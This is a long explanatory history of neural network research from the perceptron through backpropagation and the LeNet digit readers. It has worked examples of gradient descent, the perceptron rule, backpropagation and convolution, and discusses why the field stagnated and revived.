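# Stagnation and sudden progress in neural network research, from the perceptron to DeepMind's Atari results and after

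## How a neural network learns, and what stagnation means

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. It improves at a task when a training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections. Nobody writes rules for the task into the program. To make a network that reads handwritten digits, engineers collect thousands of images of digits with the correct answers, and the procedure adjusts the connections until the network's outputs mostly match those answers. For several decades the main rival was symbolic AI. Olazaran explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that a symbolic AI program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules.

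The idea dates from the 1940s. Funders and most researchers turned away from neural networks in the late 1960s, came back in the second half of the 1980s, and lost interest again in the late 1990s. Within a few years after 2012, neural networks had become the main method of artificial intelligence. In one of the best-known results of that period, a program from DeepMind, a London company, learned in 2013 to play Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score.

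### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and produces an output that depends on the sum. In the oldest version, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts published in 1943, the output is 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, give the formula, which comes to this if one leaves out a special kind of input that could switch the unit off:

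y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. If a unit has two inputs, both with weight 1, and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. McCulloch and Pitts had to work out such weights by hand. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which had weights that a procedure could adjust.

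A single unit of this kind cannot compute some functions. The standard example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. No choice of weights and threshold makes one unit compute it, but two units are enough. The first computes AND. The second adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0. If only one input is 1, the total is 1, so the output is 1.

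The AND unit in this example is a hidden unit, because it sits between the input and the output. Larger networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Deep learning means training networks with several layers between input and output.

### Adjusting a weight

Training requires a number that measures how wrong the network is. Researchers call this number the error, and they often compute it by squaring the difference between the network's output and the right answer.

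Suppose a network has one unit, one weight and no threshold, so that its output is simply w × x. The training example has x = 2 and the right answer is 6. (The best weight is obviously 3, but the procedure has to find that out.) If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The next thing to know is how the error changes when the weight changes a little. Calculus gives the slope as 2x(wx − 6), which is −16 at this point. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope: it multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result. With a learning rate of 0.05 the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Repeating this gives:

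| Step | Weight | Output | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

The learning rate matters a lot. With a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would move the weight to 5.8 and raise the error to about 31.

A real network has thousands of weights or far more, and each needs its own slope. Backpropagation computes these slopes layer by layer, from the output back. It needs units whose output changes smoothly. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the weights. This is one reason researchers replaced the step with a smooth curve.

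Even small problems can take many steps. Olazaran describes a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained on exclusive or in 1986. Training took 558 passes through the four possible inputs, or 2,232 presentations. Seymour Papert, a well-known critic of neural networks, wondered whether to be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

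### Convolution

An image gives a network one input per pixel, and a pixel means little without its neighbours. A convolutional network deals with this by applying the same small filter at every position in the image. Here is a four-by-four image, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, with a two-by-two filter and the result:

```
Image        Filter     Result
0 0 1 1      -1  1      0 2 0
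0 0 1 1      -1  1      0 2 0
0 0 1 1                 0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

At each position, the network multiplies each of the four pixels under the filter by its matching weight and adds up the products. Where the pixels are all dark or all bright, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the filter straddles the boundary between dark and bright, the sum is 2, so the column of 2s marks a vertical edge. The filter uses the same four weights at every position, whereas a layer with a separate weight for each connection between the sixteen pixels and the nine results would need 144.

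This filter is an example of a hand-designed feature, a measurement of the input that a person chose. In a convolutional network, training sets the filter weights instead. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) describes a small network of this type for reading digits. Its first layer moves five filters of 5 × 5 weights over a 29 × 29 image, two pixels at a time, and produces five maps of 13 × 13 numbers. After training, these filters look like detectors for edges, ink or crossing lines. The second layer produces fifty 5 × 5 maps, and two ordinary layers turn those into ten outputs, one per digit. The five filters in the first layer have 125 weights in total, while an ordinary layer with the same number of inputs and outputs would need about 710,000.

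An ordinary fully connected network makes no use of an image's layout. Shuffling the pixels in an image of a digit would make it unreadable to a person, but Simard and colleagues point out that if someone shuffled every image in the same way and retrained such a network, the results would be identical.

### Labels and rewards

In the examples so far, each input came with a label giving the right answer, so the error could be calculated immediately. In reinforcement learning, a program without labels takes actions, receives rewards, and must learn which actions lead to more reward.

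A program learning to play a bat-and-ball video game might score a point whenever the ball hits a brick. Nobody tells it that it should have moved the bat left at a given moment. The point arrives perhaps fifty frames after a move, and in between the program has made many other moves that may or may not have helped. It also encounters only the situations that its own moves lead to, so if it never moves left, it gets no evidence about what moving left would earn.

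One way to handle this is to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and to correct the estimate as rewards come in. If the program estimates 4 points and then earns 6, the difference of 2 is used like the error in the weight example. DeepMind's Atari player used Q-learning, a method of this kind. In deep reinforcement learning, a deep network makes these estimates or chooses the actions.

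### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the classic one for neural networks. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 × 28 pixels, and the usual score is the percentage of test images a system gets wrong. The test images have to stay out of training, since otherwise a program could do well by memorising them. Simard and colleagues also held back 10,000 of the training images for choosing their settings.

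They compared their networks with published results for other methods, including the support vector machine, which had a well-understood theory and which many researchers then preferred to neural networks. Several of the systems also trained on distorted copies of the digits. Some copies were shifted, rotated or skewed (affine distortion), and others were bent as if by an unsteady hand (elastic distortion).

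| System | Distorted copies | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | affine | 1.4% |
| Virtual support vector machine, a variant | affine | 0.6% |
| Two-layer network | none | 1.6% |
| Two-layer network | affine | 1.1% |
| Two-layer network | elastic | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | elastic | 0.4% |

Better training images more than halve the error of the same two-layer network, so a benchmark score reflects the data and the training as well as the method. The drop in error from 0.6% to 0.4% amounts to twenty digits out of 10,000 and leaves only about forty errors. With so few left, progress on the benchmark has to slow down, regardless of how fast the field is advancing.

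### Three kinds of stagnation

People who say that neural network research stagnated can mean that results on tasks stopped improving, that researchers and journals lost interest, or that funders withdrew their money. The first claim needs evidence from scores, the second from counts of papers and researchers, and the third from budgets. Several times, one of these claims has been true while another was false.

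Around 2000, interest in neural networks was falling while results kept improving. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. They reported that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading venue in the field, had noticed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those mentioning support vector machines were more likely to be. This is a second-hand report of a correlation, and perhaps weaker papers tended to use the older term, but it still suggests that the field was out of fashion. Simard and colleagues also reported an error of 0.4% on MNIST in that paper, the best result they knew of.

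Neural networks were also in commercial use by then. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using Yann LeCun's digit-reading networks on cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point the system read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

The 1970s are harder to judge. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) estimates that perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide were working on neural networks early in that decade. The field was small but still active, and Wang and Raj credit Paul Werbos with introducing backpropagation in 1974, during the supposed standstill. Whether *results* stagnated is less clear, because these researchers had no common test like MNIST for scoring their systems.

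Losing funding stopped some researchers but not others. Olazaran recounts that a group at SRI, a research institute in California, gave up neural networks in 1966 when the funding for their machine, Minos, ran out. Rosenblatt also failed to get money for the large perceptron project he wanted, but he was still building a perceptron in his final years (he died in 1971). Rappa and Debackere surveyed more than 700 neural network researchers in 1990 and found that those who had entered before the field was respectable reported being influenced less than later entrants by available funding and by the opinions of leading researchers. This is suggestive, but the survey could only reach people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, so it missed anyone who had given up in the 1970s for lack of a grant.

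When the field recovered, interest grew before large funding arrived. By Olazaran's figures, 60 people attended a conference in Santa Barbara in 1985, 1,500 attended one in San Diego in 1987, and 2,200 attended its successor in 1988. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a study of neural networks only in October 1987. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, with work due to begin by July 1989.

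Enthusiasm also exceeded what the results justified. One of the systems that excited people most was NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, did the job better. Researchers were impressed that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, compared with about fifteen years for DECtalk, though one of the people behind DECtalk replied that the comparable part had taken three years.

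Something similar holds for artificial intelligence as a whole. After the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules), grants became harder to get. But the historical account in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM) mentions no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

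Interest also depends partly on competition between methods, so a revival for one group can mean a decline for another. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines leading publication venues after AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, as deep networks began to replace older statistical methods. Researchers who kept to their existing line of work through that shift could lose impact, although persistence had helped the neural network researchers of the 1970s.

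The main cases at which opinion about neural networks turned, or might have turned, are these:

| Years | Case | Task | What the system learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1969 | Perceptron | Sorting simple patterns into classes | Labelled examples |
| 1986–mid-1990s | Backpropagation and digit reading | Reading handwritten digits on post and cheques | Labelled examples |
| 2009–2012 | Speech and ImageNet | Recognising speech; naming the object in a photograph | Mostly labelled examples |
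| 2013–2015 | Atari | Playing video games from screen pixels | The game score |
| 2015–2016 | AlphaGo | Playing the board game Go against professionals | Human games, then wins and losses |
| 2017–2026 | Language models | Writing text; later also mathematics and programming | Large amounts of text, later also rewards |

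## The perceptron and the first decline, 1957–1985

Frank Rosenblatt joined Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, after finishing his doctorate in psychology in 1956. His first report on the perceptron followed in 1957. In a 1960 answer, he said he was studying networks of nodes that work somewhat like biological neurons, "but not necessarily better" (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin, *Perceptron*, 2025).

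### How the perceptron learned

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Each sensory unit detects light at one point of a small artificial retina. Each association unit adds up signals from some of the sensory units, through fixed connections weighted +1 or −1, and switches on if the sum reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units through adjustable weights and produce the machine's output. Training changes only these adjustable weights, which is why the perceptron counts as a single-layer network.

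Suppose three association units feed one response unit, which has a threshold of 0.5. The weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3. The machine sees a pattern for which the right answer is 1, and the pattern switches on the first two association units. The sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. Rosenblatt's rule for correcting it is:

new weight = old weight + η × (right answer − output) × input

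Here η is the learning rate. If it is 0.5, the weights change like this:

| Association unit | Input | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The sum is now 0.8 and the unit outputs 1. If it had output 1 when the right answer was 0, the two active weights would have gone down by 0.5 instead. When the output is right, the weights stay the same.

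Rosenblatt published this rule in early 1960, along with a theorem. If any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights, as long as every example keeps coming back. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, told an interviewer that he did not believe the theorem at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

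A later proof takes only a few lines. The threshold is treated as one more weight, and the signs of all inputs in one of the two classes are reversed, so that every example x needs a positive weighted sum w·x. Suppose some weights w* of length 1 give every example a sum of at least γ, where γ is positive, and no example is longer than R. The weights w start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. Each mistake adds x to w. This raises w*·w by at least γ, and it raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w·x was not positive. After k mistakes, w*·w is at least kγ and the length of w is at most R√k. Because w* has length 1, w*·w cannot exceed the length of w, so kγ ≤ R√k and therefore k ≤ R²/γ².

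This limit is finite, but it can be enormous if the two classes are hard to separate, because γ is then tiny. If no suitable weights exist, the theorem does not apply.

Also in 1960, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a similar rule for a single unit they called the adaline. Their rule measures the error on the sum, before the threshold turns the sum into 0 or 1, and makes bigger corrections for bigger errors. This is gradient descent on the squared error, as in the one-weight example in the previous section. Backpropagation later extended it to several layers.

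### What the Mark I could do

Rosenblatt's group built the room-sized Mark I perceptron in the late 1950s. It had 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer (a variable resistor) turned by a small motor. Sejnowski (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the Navy's grant for the machine at about a million dollars in today's money.

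An association unit could receive signals from up to 40 photocells, and Rosenblatt's team wired them at random. He believed that the brain's fine wiring was largely random too, and he wanted to show that a learning machine did not need a precise circuit. Widrow, a rival, thought random wiring was a mistake. About thirty years later, he told Olazaran in an interview that he had taken his adaline, the size of a small suitcase, to Cornell and solved a small problem that the Mark I team then struggled to reproduce. Other groups also decided against random wiring. The builders of Minos at SRI put 100 photographic masks in front of their machine to pick out features, after reading Hubel and Wiesel's research on the visual cortex of cats.

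The Mark I could tell two patterns apart if it had been trained on very similar ones. It measured similarity by how many points of the retina two patterns shared, regardless of their shapes. A square on the left and a square on the right share no points, so training on one did not help it recognize the other. Rosenblatt described this limit himself in 1958 and again in 1962.

### What the newspapers reported in 1958

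The Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I was not finished, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704 computer belonging to the Weather Bureau. The program classified squares at random positions by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. This task suited the perceptron well, because squares on the same side tend to overlap. The perceptron could not have separated squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over both sides.

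*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to a second article in the newspaper, Rosenblatt made more limited forecasts. He expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and said that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. Instant translation of speech would need one more step, which he said was difficult. *The New Yorker* itself called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

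Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But journalists were not solely to blame for the hype, since he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office had welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support.

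Rosenblatt was much more careful in his technical writing. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections before the last layer. The two he found most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as "the square is inside the circle".

### Minsky and Papert's argument

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in New York, and they argued about perceptrons at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Seymour Papert, a mathematician, came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, and he and Minsky set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Some of the proofs took years, and they published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

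The simplest of the limits concerns exclusive or. To compute it, a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, and the fourth condition says the opposite. (If the unit needs a sum strictly above θ, the signs < and ≤ change places and the contradiction remains.)

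This limit was already known in 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive or to show the limits of single-layer networks, and Hawkins knew that intermediate units would solve the problem. A whole perceptron also has association units between the retina and the response, and an association unit that receives input from both points lets the perceptron compute exclusive or. The main theorems in Minsky and Papert's book are therefore about perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only a small part of the retina. Minsky and Papert thought that a perceptron was interesting only if it combined many small, local observations, since an association unit connected to the whole retina could solve the problem alone.

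They proved that such a machine cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even. For two points, this is exclusive or. Suppose a perceptron computes the parity of n points and no association unit is connected to more than k of them. Shuffling the points does not change the parity, so the machine still gives the right answers if it is averaged over all possible shuffles. In the averaged machine, the sum depends only on the number of active points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the sum must alternate between below and above the threshold, crossing it n times. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has degree at least n, so k must be at least n, and some association unit must be connected to the entire retina. On a retina like the Mark I's, that unit would need 400 connections, but the Mark I's association units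 could take only 40.

The other famous result is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One of the proofs limits each association unit to a small circle of the retina. It works for figures like these, if they are so long that no circle reaches both ends:

```
   A          B          C          D
┌──────┐   ───────┐   ┌───────   ────────
└──────┘   ┌──────┘   └──────┐   ┌──────┐
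────────   └───────   ───────┘   └──────┘
```

B and C are connected, while A and D are in two pieces. Going from A to B changes only the left end, and going from C to D makes the same change, so the response unit's sum changes by the same amount both times. But the sum has to rise above the threshold from A to B and fall back below it from C to D, which no set of weights can achieve.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program handles both problems easily. To test connectedness, it can erase one blob and look for anything left over. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This is a fair answer if the perceptron is a model of human vision, as it was for Rosenblatt, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a machine to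 do these tasks.

Block's other objection was that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron first because it was simple, and was more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training networks with several adjustable layers, only an intuitive judgement that the extension would be "sterile", which they left to others to confirm or reject. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about the abilities of a related two-layer machine, but that they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron".

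### Why the research declined

The common story is that this book ended neural network research for more than a decade. *The Perceptron*, an article in the university magazine IISc Connect, credits the book with triggering the first "AI winter". Sejnowski, who helped revive the field in the 1980s, writes that many people took the book's doubts about multilayer networks as definitive.

The dates don't fit this very well. Widrow's group had mostly moved to other work by about 1965 or 1966, three or more years before the book appeared, and the SRI group changed direction at the same time. Both gave technical reasons. Widrow told Olazaran that he and his students had repeatedly tried to train a network with two adjustable layers but never found a general rule for it. Nils Nilsson and Charles Rosen, of the SRI group, said the same about Minos.

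The machines were not doing well either. Minos had 6,600 adjustable weights, the most of any neural network machine of the period. In one test it learned to sort 75 map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes it was still making about five errors per pass on its training examples when a fault in the projector ended the test.

Hardware was part of the difficulty. Rosenblatt called motor-driven weights and hand-plugged wiring "intolerable solutions" for large systems. Simulating a network on a digital computer would have been easier, but the SRI group did not get a computer until June 1964. Sejnowski argues that the weak computers of the 1960s favoured writing programs over learning from data. That is plausible, but Widrow also did not know how to train a second layer, and better computers would not have solved that problem.

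Funding also drew researchers away from neural networks. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided about 75% of American funding for artificial intelligence in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated this money in a few centres, mainly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where symbolic AI was strong. At SRI, for example, the Army contract for Minos was ending, so the group hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, who taught the others the programming language LISP. The group then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to fund Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. According to Rosen, some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

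Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the theorems did not by themselves show that neural networks had to be abandoned. He thinks people came to read them that way because symbolic AI was becoming established and its proponents needed to justify their claim on resources. The evidence on funding partly supports him. But he assumes that technical superiority never settles a scientific dispute, which is hard to reconcile with his own interviews. Widrow, who had a strong interest in neural networks succeeding, says he left because he couldn't get them to work.

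Minsky and Papert's book could still have harmed the field after 1969, when Rosenblatt and others were looking for money and new researchers were choosing a field. Minsky's arguments had also been circulating long before that. He published some in 1961, and he visited SRI as a consultant. The effect is hard to measure, partly because nobody knows how large the field was at its peak. The book mentions perhaps a hundred groups, while Minsky told Olazaran there had been maybe thousands of projects.

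The rest of artificial intelligence grew while neural networks lost ground, so it is also misleading to call the period a general AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh found that the main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978.

In the expanded 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that research had slowed because of problems in the perceptrons themselves. Nobody, they wrote, had found a learning procedure better than Rosenblatt's at working out which weights were responsible for an error, and perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that harder tasks require. They added that little of significance had changed since 1969, although by then researchers were training multilayer networks with backpropagation.

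The first part of this agrees with what Widrow and the SRI researchers said. Papert (1988) acknowledged, however, that he was not a neutral observer, and compared the standard history, in which he has a part, to a fairy tale. That same year he admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had partly wanted to keep money and effort from going into what they considered misleading applications of neural networks.

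### Research that continued

Some of the early work succeeded under other names. Widrow applied his learning rule to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove interference from a signal. His group built antennas that learned to suppress jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Later modems used the rule to adjust to each telephone line, in effect using a single artificial neuron. Widrow's group changed what "adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", because neural networks were no longer popular.

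Other researchers, many of them far from the American funding agencies, kept working on multilayer networks. From 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and his colleagues in Kyiv built networks one layer at a time. Each new unit combined two earlier outputs in a quadratic formula fitted by ordinary regression. The group kept only the units that did best on data held back from the fitting, and by 1971 they had described a network with eight layers. Building one layer at a time avoided the problem Widrow had been unable to solve, because they never had to adjust all the layers together. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train multilayer networks by gradient descent, one example at a time.

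Kunihiko Fukushima, also in Japan, worked on the perceptron's difficulty recognising shapes when their position changed. His neocognitron, published in 1980, alternated layers that detected the same small features at every position in an image with layers that tolerated small shifts. It could therefore recognise a digit in a position where it had not been trained on one. Later convolutional networks have much the same layout, but the neocognitron learned its features without backpropagation.

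Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, as a way to trace how rounding errors build up in a long computation. He did not apply it to neural networks. In his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train models with many adjustable parameters, but the thesis attracted little attention until the 1980s.

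## Backpropagation and the second decline, 1986–2006

In October 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a short paper in *Nature* on using backpropagation to train networks with hidden units. Backpropagation can adjust more than one layer of weights, and Widrow and the SRI group had looked in the 1960s for a rule that could do this. Within three years of the paper, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits from real mail. By the end of the 1990s, however, most researchers had turned to other methods, partly because networks much larger than the digit readers took too long to train or learned badly.

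### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Training examples give the correct output for a network, but not for its hidden units. The chain rule of calculus makes it possible to train the hidden units anyway. Changing a hidden unit's weight changes that unit's output, which changes the network's output, which changes the error. Multiplying these three effects gives the effect of the weight on the error.

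Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, s, through the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

h = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The slope of this curve is h(1 − h). To keep the arithmetic short, the output unit here only adds up what it receives, so y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. If the right answer is t, the error is (y − t)². For the first hidden unit, the calculation runs from the output back to the input like this:

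| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Effect of the output on the error, d | 2(y − t) |
| Slope for the output weight v₁ | d × h₁ |
| Effect of the hidden unit's sum on the error, g₁ | d × v₁ × h₁(1 − h₁) |
| Slope for w₁₁, the weight from x₁ to this unit | g₁ × x₁ |

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 1. With the starting weights in the next table, the first hidden unit's sum is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, so h₁ is 0.5. The second unit's sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, so h₂ is 0.731. The output is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.134 and the error is 0.749.

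Going back, d is −1.731. This makes g₁ equal to −1.731 × 1 × 0.25 = −0.433, and g₂ equal to −1.731 × (−0.5) × 0.197 = 0.170. The signs differ because the second hidden unit has a negative output weight, so the network has to lower that unit's output to raise its own. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows:

| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1.000 | −0.866 | 1.087 |
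| v₂ | −0.500 | −1.266 | −0.373 |
| w₁₁ | 0.400 | −0.433 | 0.443 |
| w₁₂ | −0.200 | −0.866 | −0.113 |
| w₂₁ | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| w₂₂ | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.366 |

The same inputs now give an output of 0.335 and an error of 0.442. In a deeper network, the step that produced g₁ repeats at each layer. If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, the contributions from those units add up.

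One could also find the slopes by trial, changing one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring how the error changes. That takes an extra run for every weight, or 60,000 extra runs per example for a network with 60,000 weights. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass.

### Who had it first

Others had worked on backpropagation before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea to the control theory of the early 1960s. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and Werbos's 1974 thesis followed. Around 1985, David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version for neural networks. LeCun described his early version as giving every hidden unit a "virtual target", without mentioning slopes.

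Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has argued for years that Linnainmaa deserves the credit. He has his own stake in the field's history. His *Deep Learning* (2019) dates many of the ideas behind the later boom to a single year, 1990–1991, in his Munich laboratory. But on dates alone he is right that the calculation is Linnainmaa's, and Werbos has the better claim to proposing it for learning.

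The method was therefore available for at least twelve years before most of the field took it up. According to LeCun and colleagues, one reason for the delay was that researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights where every small change makes the error worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. In the early 1980s, experiments with other networks, such as Boltzmann machines, suggested that local minima rarely did much harm. Nobody could explain why, and LeCun and colleagues still called it "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" in 1998.

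The 1986 paper also showed how hidden units could be useful. In one example, a network learned how the members of two families were related, and some of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although no input described either. Werbos and Linnainmaa had given no comparable demonstration. The result appealed to cognitive scientists who suspected that the brain spreads knowledge over many units rather than storing it as explicit symbols. By 1986 researchers also had much better computers than in 1974, and could try the method themselves.

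### Reading digits at Bell Laboratories

LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto. His group wanted a network to learn directly from images. An earlier Bell system had used hand-designed filters in its first layers.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Contractors had already found the zip codes and separated them into single digits, which the researchers shrank to 16 × 16 pixels.

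The network had three hidden layers. The first produced twelve maps of 8 × 8 numbers, each with its own 5 × 5 filter, and the second combined these into twelve 4 × 4 maps. The third had 30 ordinary units and was followed by ten outputs. Because the filters used the same weights at every position, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers.

Training took 23 passes through the digits and three days on a Sun workstation. The network then got 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits (102) wrong. A post office can send doubtful digits to a person, and the group found that setting aside 12.1% of the test digits reduced the error on the rest to 1%. This figure is a little optimistic because they chose the cut-off using the same test digits.

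The convolutional layout improved accuracy. In the same zip code experiments, an ordinary network with 40 hidden units and slightly more adjustable weights misclassified 8.1% of the test digits, a higher rate than the convolutional network's. The hand-designed system also did slightly worse than the convolutional network, even though its designers had built in far more knowledge about digits.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, described a second network, with only 2,578 adjustable weights, and reported a test error of 3.4%. The researchers had added 700 printed digits to the test, and the network got all of those right. Its error on the handwritten digits alone was about 4.6%, only slightly better than the earlier 5.0%. About half of the mistakes came from digits that the contractors had cut out badly, and another quarter from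 wrong labels, so even a perfect reader would have got many of them wrong.

By 1998 the group had MNIST, a larger and cleaner collection. It mixes digits written by Census Bureau employees with digits written by high-school students. The employees' handwriting was much easier to read, so training a network on one set and testing it on the other would have given a misleading result. LeNet-5, the group's best-known network, has seven layers, 345,308 connections and about 60,000 adjustable weights.

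| Network | Adjustable weights | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code network, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 | 5.0% |
| Second zip code network | 2,578 | 9,840, some printed | 3.4% |
| LeNet-1 on MNIST | about 2,600 | 60,000 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 on MNIST | about 17,000 | 60,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | about 60,000 | 60,000 | 0.95% |

Only the results in the last three rows come from the same test. Adding distorted copies of the training digits to the training set lowered LeNet-5's error to 0.8%. LeCun and colleagues printed all 82 digits that it still misclassified. Some are ambiguous, but a person could easily read several of the others.

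### Why deeper networks were hard to train

The factor h(1 − h) in the formula for g₁ causes trouble in deep networks. It is largest when h is 0.5, and even then it is only 0.25. Every extra sigmoid layer multiplies the slope by another factor of this kind. Leaving the weights aside, the product can be no larger than this:

| Sigmoid layers | Largest possible product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 |
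| 4 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 0.000015 |

When a network has what researchers call a vanishing gradient, training adjusts the weights near the output but hardly changes those near the input from their random starting values.

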